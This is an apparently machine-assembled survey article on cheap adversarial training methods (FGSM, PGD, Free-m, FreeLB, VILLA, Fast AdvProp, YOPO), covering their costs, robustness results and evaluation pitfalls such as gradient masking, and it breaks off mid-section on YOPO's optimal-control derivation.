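# Cheap adversarial training: free, fast and single-step methods

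## What adversarial training is and why it is expensive

Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network keep its answer when someone makes small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier that labels ordinary photographs very accurately will usually mislabel the same photographs after an attacker adds a faint pattern computed to fool it, and a person often cannot see the difference. Adversarial training computes these altered images, called adversarial examples, during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. The method has outlasted most of its rivals, but producing the altered images usually takes several times more computation than the learning itself.

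Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give a well-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 categories), and changed its label for an image from "panda" to "gibbon" by moving each pixel value by about one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. They explain this by treating a network's score as a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn. For a fixed ε, this change grows with n, which is about 150,000 for a typical ImageNet input.

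### The budget and the objective

Whether a defence works depends on what the attacker may do. The attacker is usually limited by a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, ε is usually 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and 2/255 to 4/255 on ImageNet. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that real attackers don't obey such a rule, but defend it because a network that fails under this narrow rule will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one.

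Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of training under a budget as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss, which is large when the network does badly. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed perturbation that increases the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem justifies this split. For smooth functions, the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation is also the gradient of the worst-case loss, so the program can find δ, hold it fixed, and update the weights as if x + δ were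 a normal training image. Neural networks do not quite satisfy the theorem's conditions, and no one finds the exact worst δ, but Mądry and colleagues saw the worst-case loss fall steadily in practice.

Exact inner maximisation is usually intractable. Even for a CIFAR-10 image, it involves choosing 3,072 pixel values. Adversarial training therefore runs a short approximate search, called the inner loop, before each weight update, and the compute it needs depends almost entirely on the length of that loop.

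The shortest useful search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The program computes how the loss changes with each pixel, keeps only the sign, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the idea with smaller steps of size α:

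$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y))\big)$$

The projection Π clips every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. In *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), Π also keeps the altered image inside the valid pixel range. PGD normally starts from a random δ. PGD-K means PGD with K steps. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with PGD-7, using a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.

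### A two-pixel example

Take an "image" of two pixels, a budget of 0.1, and a loss that is exactly linear in the perturbation:

$$L = 1 + 3\delta_1 - \delta_2$$

The gradient is (3, −1), so FGSM moves to (0.1, −0.1) and the loss rises from 1 to 1.4. This is the highest loss in the allowed square, because each pixel contributes its own term to the sum, and each term is largest when its pixel moves by the full budget in the direction of its gradient's sign. The size of the gradient does not matter, so FGSM uses only the sign. FGSM also finds the exact maximum for logistic regression, where the loss always rises with one weighted sum of the pixels.

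Now bend the loss along the first pixel:

$$L = 1 + 3\delta_1 - 40\delta_1^2 - \delta_2$$

The gradient at the original image is still (3, −1), so FGSM takes the same step to (0.1, −0.1). The loss rises and then falls along that step, ending at 1.0, where it started. The true maximum is about 1.156, at (0.0375, −0.1). Because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, four steps of 0.025, starting from zero, bring it to (0.05, −0.1), where the loss is 1.15, close to the maximum.

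So how well FGSM works depends on how close to linear the loss is. Real networks are less linear than the original linear explanation assumed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random directions.

### Counting the cost

Training compute is naturally measured in passes, each consisting of one forward and one backward computation through the whole network. Standard training needs one pass per weight update. FGSM training needs two, one for the gradient with respect to the image and one for the gradient with respect to the weights. PGD-K training needs K + 1, as Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, because each of the K attack steps takes a complete pass and the weight update takes one more. PGD-7 should therefore need eight times as much compute as standard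 training, and PGD-10 eleven times as much.

Measured times are somewhat lower. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues report 780 minutes for standard training and 5,418 for PGD-7, a factor of 6.9. On CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, the factors were 2.5 for PGD-2 (three passes) and 6.4 for PGD-7. This may be partly because an attack step needs no gradients for the weights, so a careful implementation can skip that part of the backward computation. Data loading and other fixed overhead also lower the ratio.

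These factors limited who could do the research on ImageNet. Kannan and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, used 53 workers to scale PGD training to ImageNet, 50 to compute gradients and three as backups. Spreading the work over more machines shortens training time but doesn't reduce the total number of passes.

Pass counts can mislead much more badly when a method does something unusual between passes. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase and timed them under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training took 1,996 seconds and PGD training 6,954, a factor of 3.5, where counting passes would predict 4 for PGD-7 or 5.5 for PGD-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, the picture gets stranger:

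| Training method | Time (seconds) | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8,109 | 4.56 |
| FGSM-MEP-CS | 10,623 | 21.21 |
| PGD | 28,575 | 4.47 |
| GradAlign | 35,944 | 6.76 |

GradAlign takes a single attack step but adds a penalty on the gradients, and differentiating that penalty takes so much computation that the method is slower than PGD. FGSM-MEP-CS also takes a single step, but it reuses perturbations from earlier epochs (full trips through the training set), so it has to store them for every training image. For 100,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, one set of perturbations takes about 5 GB at four bytes per value, and the method also stores gradient history. PGD makes the most passes in its inner loop but needs the least memory of the four methods, because the program can discard each pass's intermediate results before it begins the next.

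### Testing a defence

A trained network's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack within the budget. Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack, and it is only an upper limit on the true value because an attack can miss harmful perturbations that exist. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD-7 had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

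More steps are not always enough. Change the two-pixel loss once more, to

$$L = 1 + 3\delta_1 - \delta_2 + 200\delta_2^3$$

The gradient at the image still points towards lowering the second pixel. PGD from the centre follows it and gets stuck near δ₂ = −0.04, where the loss is about 1.33. The worst perturbation is at the opposite edge, at (0.1, 0.1), where the loss is 1.4. PGD reaches it from any start with δ₂ above 0.04. About three in ten random starts meet that condition, so ten independent restarts have a 97% chance of reaching it at least once. Evaluators therefore run PGD several times per image and count the image as robust only if every run fails.

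That last loss is a small example of gradient masking, in which a harmful perturbation exists but the gradients an attacker would use lead away from it. Carlini and colleagues stress that masking can make gradient-based attacks fail without shrinking the set of harmful perturbations. Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, note that masking is easy to produce by accident, and that a practitioner who sees the attacks fail may mistake the network for a robust one. This mistake was common. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. PGD adversarial training was among the nine and held up, with 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

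Athalye and colleagues list some warning signs. One is a single-step attack that beats an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative attack is stuck. Another is an attack without access to the network that beats one with full access. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds a sign that seems to contradict the first, a large drop in accuracy when the evaluator moves from a reasonable single-step attack to a multi-step one. Both signs make sense because gradients can fail in different places. When the single-step attack is stronger, they fail somewhere along the iterative attack's path. When the multi-step attack is much stronger, they are already useless at the image itself, which is the case that matters for cheap training.

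The standard test today is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). It addresses two weaknesses they found in ordinary PGD. The fixed step size is often a poor choice, and the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero when the network is almost certain of the right class. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of twice the budget. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. They also designed a replacement loss, which divides the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring other class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, but it doesn't change this ratio.

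AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss
- Auto-PGD on the new loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without random components and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The robust accuracy of the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Another network had 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss but 0.00% with the new loss.

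An image that survives takes about a thousand passes in the two Auto-PGD attacks alone. That is practical once per test image but not before every weight update, so the training attack will always be weaker than the test attack. Judging a network with something like its training attack can be misleading, because the network has had all of training to adapt to it. Even a moderately strong test can rank two methods in the wrong order. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results, a single-step method called LIET beats PGD training with weight averaging (which keeps a running average of the network's weights) by 56.69% to 55.05% under PGD-10. Under AutoAttack, LIET trails by 49.99% to 50.49%.

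### The early failure of single-step training

Training on FGSM examples is as old as FGSM itself. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a network's error on FGSM examples of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they measured this with the same attack they had used in training.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet. Their training attack was a variant of FGSM that pushes each image toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. At a budget of 4/255, the trained network classified 74.0% of images correctly under this one-step attack, close to its clean accuracy of 77.6%. Under the iterative version of the same attack, its accuracy was only 7.5%, against 5.5% for a network with no adversarial training, so nearly all the robustness it gained was to the one-step attack. They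 also found that networks trained on plain FGSM could score higher on attacked images than on clean ones. They called this label leaking, because FGSM uses the correct label to build the perturbation, and its output is so predictable that the network can learn to infer the label from it. Training on iterative examples took a lot of computation and brought no benefit in their experiments.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* why training can fail when a single step replaces the inner maximisation. The training objective then does not distinguish between two ways of reaching a low loss. The network can become robust, so that no allowed perturbation does much harm, or it can bend its loss sharply around each training image, so that the single step lands somewhere harmless while much worse perturbations remain nearby.

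They found the bent kind in the ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues. A single-step attack reached 19% of the loss of an iterative attack on a standard network, but only 7% on the network trained with single-step attacks. The cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradients pointed the wrong way rather than vanishing, since their average size rose from 0.10 to 0.17. At a budget of 16/256, one-step perturbations computed on a different, undefended network caused 36.3% errors, compared with 26.6% for perturbations computed on the network itself, which is a classic sign of gradient masking.

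Mądry and colleagues also found, on smaller datasets, that FGSM-trained networks showed no robustness to PGD at large perturbation budgets. They noted an exception for small budgets, where the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same adversarial example as PGD.

That exception attracted little attention at the time. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), who later revived single-step training with random starting points in *Fast Is Better than Free*, wrote that it had "long been dismissed as ineffective". They reproduced the failure with the original method, which starts the step at the unmodified image. Their network reached 85.18% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0.00% under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. A sudden collapse of this kind during training is now called catastrophic overfitting. At the time, training a robust network still required the K + 1 passes.

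## Free adversarial training: one gradient for two updates

A backward pass that computes how the loss changes with each pixel also does most of the computation needed to find how the loss changes with each weight. PGD training uses the K passes of its inner loop only to update the attack. Shafahi and colleagues proposed computing both gradients in every pass and using them to update both the attack and the weights. They called this method free adversarial training. It is usually written Free-m, where m is the number of times in a row that the program uses each minibatch (the small group of images used to compute a weight update).

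### The algorithm

1. Before training begins, set the perturbation δ to zero.
2. Take a minibatch, add δ to its images, and run one forward and one backward pass. The pass gives the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights, $g_\theta$, and the gradient of each image's loss with respect to its pixels, $g_x$.
3. Update the weights with learning rate τ: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau g_\theta$.
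4. Update the perturbation with a full-budget step and clip it: $\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}(\delta + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_x), -\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the same minibatch until it has had m passes.
6. Go on to the next minibatch without resetting δ.

Step 5 replays each minibatch because one pass gives only one attack step, and a one-step attack is weak. Replaying every minibatch m times would multiply the compute by m, so Shafahi and colleagues also divide the number of epochs by m.

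Ordinary training for 200 epochs on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, in minibatches of 128, takes 391 passes per epoch and 78,200 in all, each followed by a weight update. Free-8 goes through the data 25 times, with 391 × 8 = 3,128 passes each time, so it also makes 78,200 passes and 78,200 updates. PGD-7 training for 200 epochs makes the same number of updates but needs eight passes for each, or 625,600 in all.

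The attack in Free-m is cruder than PGD. Because δ starts at zero and every step has size ε, each entry of δ is always −ε, 0 or ε. A nonzero entry stays at ±ε if the next step has the same sign and returns to zero if the sign is reversed. On the first pass over a new minibatch, the images carry perturbations computed for the previous minibatch, and the last attack step on a minibatch is never used on that minibatch's images. With m = 8, an image therefore gets seven attack steps of its own per visit, as many as in PGD-7, but the network trains on it after each step.

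A perturbation computed for one image may be a better starting point for attacking another than no perturbation, because networks are vulnerable to universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that cause errors on many different images. *SORA* (2026), which trains Free-8 for ten epochs as a baseline, mentions these patterns when it describes the method.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

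Shafahi and colleagues trained Wide ResNets (convolutional networks with many channels per layer) at several values of m. The table shows robust accuracy against PGD-20 with ten restarts on CIFAR-10 and against PGD-100 on CIFAR-100.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | Minutes | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 | 78.84% | 0.00% | 811 |
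| Free-2 | 91.45% | 33.41% | 816 | 69.20% | 14.86% | 816 |
| Free-4 | 87.83% | 40.73% | 800 | 65.28% | 20.15% | 767 |
| Free-6 | – | – | – | 64.87% | 23.18% | 791 |
| Free-8 | 85.96% | 46.33% | 785 | 62.13% | 25.58% | 780 |
| Free-10 | 83.94% | 45.94% | 785 | 59.27% | 24.88% | 776 |
| PGD-2 | – | – | – | 67.94% | 16.50% | 2,053 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.53% | 5,418 | 59.87% | 22.52% | 5,157 |

On CIFAR-10, Free-8 has 1.3 points lower clean accuracy than PGD-7 but 0.8 points higher robust accuracy, and it trains in about a seventh of the time. On CIFAR-100, it is better on both measures. Clean accuracy varied little across five separate runs of Free-8 on CIFAR-10 (85.95 ± 0.14%). With a wider network, larger minibatches and m = 10, robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose to 48.03%, about the same as the 47.98% achieved by YOPO, a method from the same year that includes Free-m as a special case.

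When a method matches another that uses far more compute, there is reason to suspect gradient masking. Shafahi and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that it changed most along the adversarial direction, much as in a PGD-trained network, so the gradients were useful to the attack. Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024) give stronger evidence in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*. They attacked their own networks with Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't explain why the Free-trained networks were more robust to it than the PGD-trained ones.

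### What replay costs

Clean accuracy falls as m rises, possibly because of the replay. A network that trains on the same 128 images eight times in a row, then not again until the next pass through the data, might forget what it learned from them. Another possible cause is training on perturbed images, which also lowers clean accuracy in PGD training.

Shafahi and colleagues trained networks on unperturbed images with replay to separate the effect of replay from that of the perturbed images. Small values of m made little difference to clean accuracy, and even at m = 16 it was higher than with PGD-7 training on both datasets. For large m it dropped sharply. Most of Free-8's nine-point loss in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come from the perturbed images. Going from m = 8 to m = 10 lowers both clean and robust accuracy on both datasets, so the longer attack no longer makes up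 for fewer passes through the data. The best m depends on the dataset, and on ImageNet it was 4.

Replay also has a less visible drawback. PGD holds the weights fixed while it searches for a perturbation. Free-m updates them after every step, so each perturbation is computed for weights that have changed by the time it is used. Each weight update also responds to the previous perturbation. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) call this the "stale gradient" problem in *FreeLB*.

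A one-pixel example shows the worst that can happen. Take a pixel x = −1, a weight w = 0.05, a budget of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.1, and the loss

$$L = 1 - w(x + \delta)$$

With δ = 0 the loss is 1.05. The gradient for the pixel is −0.05, so the attack step moves δ to −0.1, which would raise the loss to 1.055 if the weight did not change. But the gradient for the weight is 1, so the same pass also moves w to −0.05. With the new weight, the perturbed pixel has a loss of 0.945 and the unaltered pixel has a loss of 0.95, so the attack has made the image slightly easier to classify.

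Most updates to a real network are too small to reverse many signs, and the CIFAR results suggest the damage is tolerable at a budget of 8/255. Zhu and colleagues expect the problem to grow with the step size.

### Failure at larger budgets

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) report the most discouraging results for Free-m in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds per method, and attacked each network with 50-step PGD and ten restarts at the perturbation budget used in training. FGSM-RS in the table is single-step training from a random starting point.

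| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| Free-8 | 77.92% | 45.90% | 48.10% | 0.00% |
| PGD-2 | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| PGD-10 | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

At a budget of 16/255, Free-8 has no robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy varies by about ten points between seeds. Andriushchenko and Flammarion classify this as catastrophic overfitting, which also occurs in FGSM training, though Free-m overfits this way only at larger budgets than FGSM. It makes sense that both methods fail this way, because every attack step in Free-m moves by the full budget, as in FGSM.

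The results on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, were worse. At 8/255, robust accuracy averaged 43.16% with a standard deviation of 12.3 points. At 12/255, all five networks predicted the same digit for every image, which was correct 18.5% of the time.

Even in the 8/255 column, Free-8 compares less favorably than it did in the original comparison. It has the lowest clean accuracy of the four methods and is 4 points less robust than PGD-10. To get comparable results, Andriushchenko and Flammarion also had to train it for 96 epochs, against 30 for the other methods. Even if those epochs count replays, as in the original scheme, each image took 96 passes, compared with 60 for FGSM-RS and 90 for PGD-2. PGD-2 had better clean accuracy and robustness with slightly less computation. The sevenfold saving that Shafahi and colleagues found is real, but they measured it against PGD-7 on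 a long schedule. Much of the advantage disappears when the baseline uses a short schedule and few attack steps.

### Does it generalize better?

Adversarial training overfits badly. A network can resist attacks on nearly all its training images and on fewer than half of its test images. Cheng and colleagues measured this generalization gap, the difference between robust accuracy on training images and on test images, for ResNet-18 at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

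| Training | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 95.1% | 43.7% | 51.4 |
| FGSM-RS | 81.4% | 38.9% | 42.5 |
| Free-2 | 37.9% | 28.2% | 9.7 |
| Free-4 | 63.7% | 46.3% | 17.4 |
| Free-8 | 55.6% | 48.2% | 7.4 |
| Free-10 | 52.7% | 46.9% | 5.8 |

Free-8 fits its training images far less well than PGD-10 but does better on test images. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100, where the gap between training and test accuracy is 11.8 points for Free-8 and 75.7 for PGD-10.

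To explain this, Cheng and colleagues use uniform stability. A training algorithm is stable if swapping one training image for another hardly changes the worst-case loss of the finished network on any image. A standard theorem then limits the expected generalization gap, measured in loss, to the size of that change. For T weight updates and n training images, they prove upper bounds that grow as follows:

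$$\text{PGD-style: } \left(\frac{T}{n}\right)^{\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}} \qquad\qquad \text{Free-}m\text{: } \frac{T^{\frac{\lambda'}{\lambda'+1}}}{n}$$

The constants λ and λ′ depend on the learning rate and on how smooth the loss is. λ′ also grows with the budget and the attack step size.

Suppose both constants equal 1 and the number of epochs is fixed, so that T grows in proportion to n. The PGD-style bound then stays the same as the dataset grows, while the Free-m bound shrinks like 1/√n, so four times as many images would halve it. A rough intuition is that a tiny change in the weights can make an exact search for the worst perturbation jump from one edge of the budget to the opposite edge, so two nearly identical networks would train on quite different images. Perturbations built from a few gradient steps diverge more slowly. *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (2020) had already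 concluded that, for nonconvex min-max problems in general, updating both sides at once should generalize better than solving the inner problem first.

The theory supports the experiments less than it seems to. It assumes a smooth loss, a shrinking learning rate and, for PGD-style training, an exact inner maximisation, which PGD only approximates in practice. The version of Free-m in the proof draws a new random perturbation for each minibatch instead of carrying over the old one. Both results are upper bounds, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, so a larger bound doesn't establish a larger gap.

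The constants are a bigger problem. λ′ includes a term raised to the power m − 1, and that term contains the reciprocal of the smallest gradient norm the network produces. Cheng and colleagues measured gradient norms down to the order of 0.001, which puts a factor of around a thousand into the term. With λ′ that large, the Free-m bound hardly shrinks with more data. The theory also gives single-step training a bound of the same favourable form, but the measured gap for single-step training was 42.5 points.

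Fewer passes through the data may explain much of the difference. As m rises from 4 to 10, the gap falls from 17.4 to 5.8 points, but the network also sees each image on fewer separate occasions. PGD-10 training ran for 200 epochs, which gave the network time to memorise the training set. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, PGD-10 trained nearly the same network for only 30 epochs and reached 50.04% on test images, above every Free-m result in the table. Free-m does overfit less than the 200-epoch PGD-10 run, but a shorter PGD-10 run may do so too.

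Simultaneous updates also narrowed the gap for TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for predictions that change under attack. On CIFAR-10, Cheng and colleagues' Free-TRADES cut the gap from 35.3 to 11.4 points, while test robustness was almost unchanged at 49.8%, compared with 50.4% for TRADES.

### FreeLB: accumulating gradients for language models

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary test data in image classification but often raises it in language models. Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB ("free large-batch"), which also uses the shared backward pass, to get more of this benefit when fine-tuning pretrained language models (training them further on a particular task).

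A word can't move by 8/255, so FreeLB perturbs the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. The budget limits the overall length of the perturbation instead of each entry. From a random start δ₀, the program takes K attack steps and collects the weight gradient at each one, but leaves the weights alone until the end:

$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau g$$

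The weights stay fixed during the search, so the gradients are no longer stale. The averaged gradient also acts like one from a minibatch K times larger, with K differently perturbed copies of each example.

FreeLB makes K passes per weight update, one fewer than PGD-K but K times as many as ordinary fine-tuning, so it isn't free in the sense that Free-m is. Zhu and colleagues concede that the overhead is significant.

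Dropout, which switches off a random subset of a network's units on each pass, causes a version of the stale-gradient problem. If the subset changes between attack steps, each step targets a different network, so FreeLB keeps the same subset for all K steps. On RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa-large's median score over five runs was 85.6 with ordinary fine-tuning, 87.1 with FreeLB and changing subsets, and 88.1 with FreeLB and fixed subsets. The standard deviation between runs was over a point, so the gain from fixing the subsets could partly be luck, but the three methods ranked in the same order on the two other tasks in that comparison.

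On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4. An ensemble of RoBERTa-large networks scored 88.8, against 88.5 for the existing RoBERTa entry. On a set of hard grade-school science questions, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 65.4%. Zhu and colleagues found that FreeLB consistently outperformed both PGD and Free-m on GLUE's development sets. One of five Free-m runs on RTE failed to converge.

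On RTE, a strong attack that perturbed the embeddings raised the loss by a median of 0.00051 for the ordinary network, 0.00047 after PGD training and 0.00030 after FreeLB. This test measures robustness to an attacker who can edit the embeddings directly, so it is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who can only change words.

### VILLA: images and text together

*Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applies FreeLB to models that answer questions about pictures. Its method, VILLA, perturbs one kind of input at a time, either the word embeddings or the features that an object detector extracts from regions of the image. It does not perturb the pixels, because the aim is to improve ordinary performance. VILLA also penalizes the model when a perturbation changes its probabilities, even if its top answer stays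 the same.

Gan and colleagues applied VILLA to UNITER, then the leading model of this kind, during both pretraining and fine-tuning. The large version improved from 74.02% to 74.87% on a standard question-answering test, and from 62.8% to 65.7% on a harder test in which the model must also pick the right justification for its answer. For the smaller version, adversarial pretraining alone raised the average score over six tasks by 0.51 points, adversarial fine-tuning alone by 0.82, and both together by 1.15.

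Much of the gain comes from the added penalty. When Gan and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller UNITER with plain FreeLB, its question-answering accuracy rose only from 72.70% to 72.82%. VILLA's fine-tuning raised it to 73.29%.

VILLA's "free" adversarial training is again not literally free, since each step takes K times as much compute as an ordinary step, usually with K = 3. Gan and colleagues limited the extra compute by starting adversarial training late. The large model had 425,000 ordinary pretraining steps followed by 75,000 adversarial ones, which together took about as much compute as 650,000 ordinary steps, or 30% more than the original 500,000.

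### Fast AdvProp and the batch-normalization leak

AdvProp, which Cihang Xie and colleagues introduced in 2020, showed that adversarial examples can also raise image classifiers' accuracy on clean images. It relies on batch normalization layers, which rescale each internal value using its mean and variance across the minibatch. Perturbed images have different statistics from clean ones, so AdvProp gives them their own batch normalization layers while sharing the rest of the network. The drawback is the extra computation. Each image needs one pass for its clean version, K passes to construct its adversarial version and one more to learn from it, for a total of seven with the usual K = 5.

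Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, brought this down to the compute of ordinary training. They attack only 20% of the images in each minibatch and leave the others clean. For the attacked images, they add random noise and run one pass, which supplies both a weight gradient and the direction of a single attack step. A second pass, on the resulting adversarial images, supplies another weight gradient, and one update combines all the gradients. This takes an average of 1.2 passes per image, so they cut training from 105 epochs to 87 to match the compute of ordinary training.

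At first, reusing gradients made the loss numerically undefined when batch normalization ran in test mode, as it normally does during attacks. Test mode uses long-run averages instead of the current minibatch's statistics. Switching to the minibatch's statistics fixed the loss but introduced an information leak. Accuracy on the adversarial training images rose to 88.0%, compared with 73.3% on the clean ones, even though adversarial images should be harder to classify.

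This happens because the shared mean and variance make each image's output depend on the other images in its group, so a perturbation computed within a group can carry information about the whole group. When the same images came back together for the second pass, the network could use that information as a shortcut to the labels. Mei and colleagues identify this as a form of the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues had found in FGSM training. They fixed it by shuffling the adversarial images between processors before the second pass, so that each was normalized with different images. Training accuracy then looked normal, and validation accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.1%.

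The method needed two further corrections to beat ordinary training. An attacked image goes through two passes and would count double, so each of its gradients gets half weight. The separate normalization layers are trained on only part of the data and learn too slowly, so their gradients are scaled up. Together, these corrections raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.20%, which was no better than ordinary training, to 76.53%.

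For ResNet-50, Fast AdvProp improved ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 76.5% and lowered the error score on images with noise, blur and similar corruptions from 58.5 to 56.4. Full AdvProp reached 77.0% and 52.0 with seven times the computation, but only 66.8% and 66.2 when Mei and colleagues cut its epochs to match the computation of ordinary training. Fast AdvProp's small gain in clean accuracy disappeared for ResNet-101, but the benefit on corrupted images held for all three networks they tested. In object detection, Fast AdvProp left the score on clean images at 35.8 and raised the score on corrupted images from 17.6 to 19.0.

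Mei and colleagues randomly choose which images to attack. *EntProp* (2024) reports that choosing those with the most uncertain predictions improves Fast AdvProp's accuracy on CIFAR-100 with slightly more computation, but the combination still performs worse than EntProp's own method.

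## YOPO: updating the perturbation through the first layer only

Free adversarial training saves computation by using every pass to update both the weights and the attack. *You Only Propagate Once* (YOPO), published the same year by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), also trains the weights on perturbations from partway through the attack. It is designed to get several attack steps out of each pass by running most of them through the network's first layer alone.

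### The algorithm

Write the network as a first layer f₀ followed by all the other layers, g. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is a product of two factors:

$$\nabla_\delta L = J_0(x+\delta)^\top p, \qquad p = \nabla_{f_0} L\big(g(f_0(x+\delta)),\, y\big)$$

Here p measures how the loss changes with each output of the first layer, and the matrix J₀ measures how those outputs change with each pixel. Computing p takes a full pass. Multiplying it by J₀ involves only the first layer, which is a small part of a deep network. YOPO therefore computes p once, freezes it and reuses it for several steps. The version called YOPO-m-n works as follows:

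1. Choose a starting perturbation δ for each image in the minibatch.
2. Run a full pass on x + δ to get p.
3. Keep p fixed and take n steps through the first layer: $\delta \leftarrow \Pi\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(J_0(x+\delta)^\top p)\big)$.
4. Add the weight gradient at the new perturbation to a running sum: $U \leftarrow U + \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$.
5. Do steps 2 to 4 m times, then update the weights once: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau U$.

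Step 4 does not need a separate pass in most rounds, because the next round starts at the same perturbation and one pass can compute both gradients. Only the last round would need an extra pass, which Zhang and colleagues don't count. Their formula for step 3 also omits the sign and the projection Π, but their step size on CIFAR-10 is 2/255, the usual size for PGD's sign steps.

By Zhang and colleagues' count, YOPO-5-3 makes five full passes and 15 updates through the first layer only per weight update, while PGD-10 makes 11 full passes. They found that m × n in YOPO-m-n must be slightly larger than the number of PGD steps to get comparable results.

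### What the maximum principle contributes

Zhang and colleagues derived this algorithm from optimal control, the theory of how to steer a system that changes over time, such as a rocket, so as to minimise some objective. This is hard because an early decision affects everything that comes later. Pontryagin's maximum principle breaks the problem into separate moments. It assigns each moment a list of numbers, the costate, which measures how a small change in the system at that moment would affect the final value of the objective. Given the right costates, the best decision at each moment must optimise a function of that moment alone, called the Hamiltonian.

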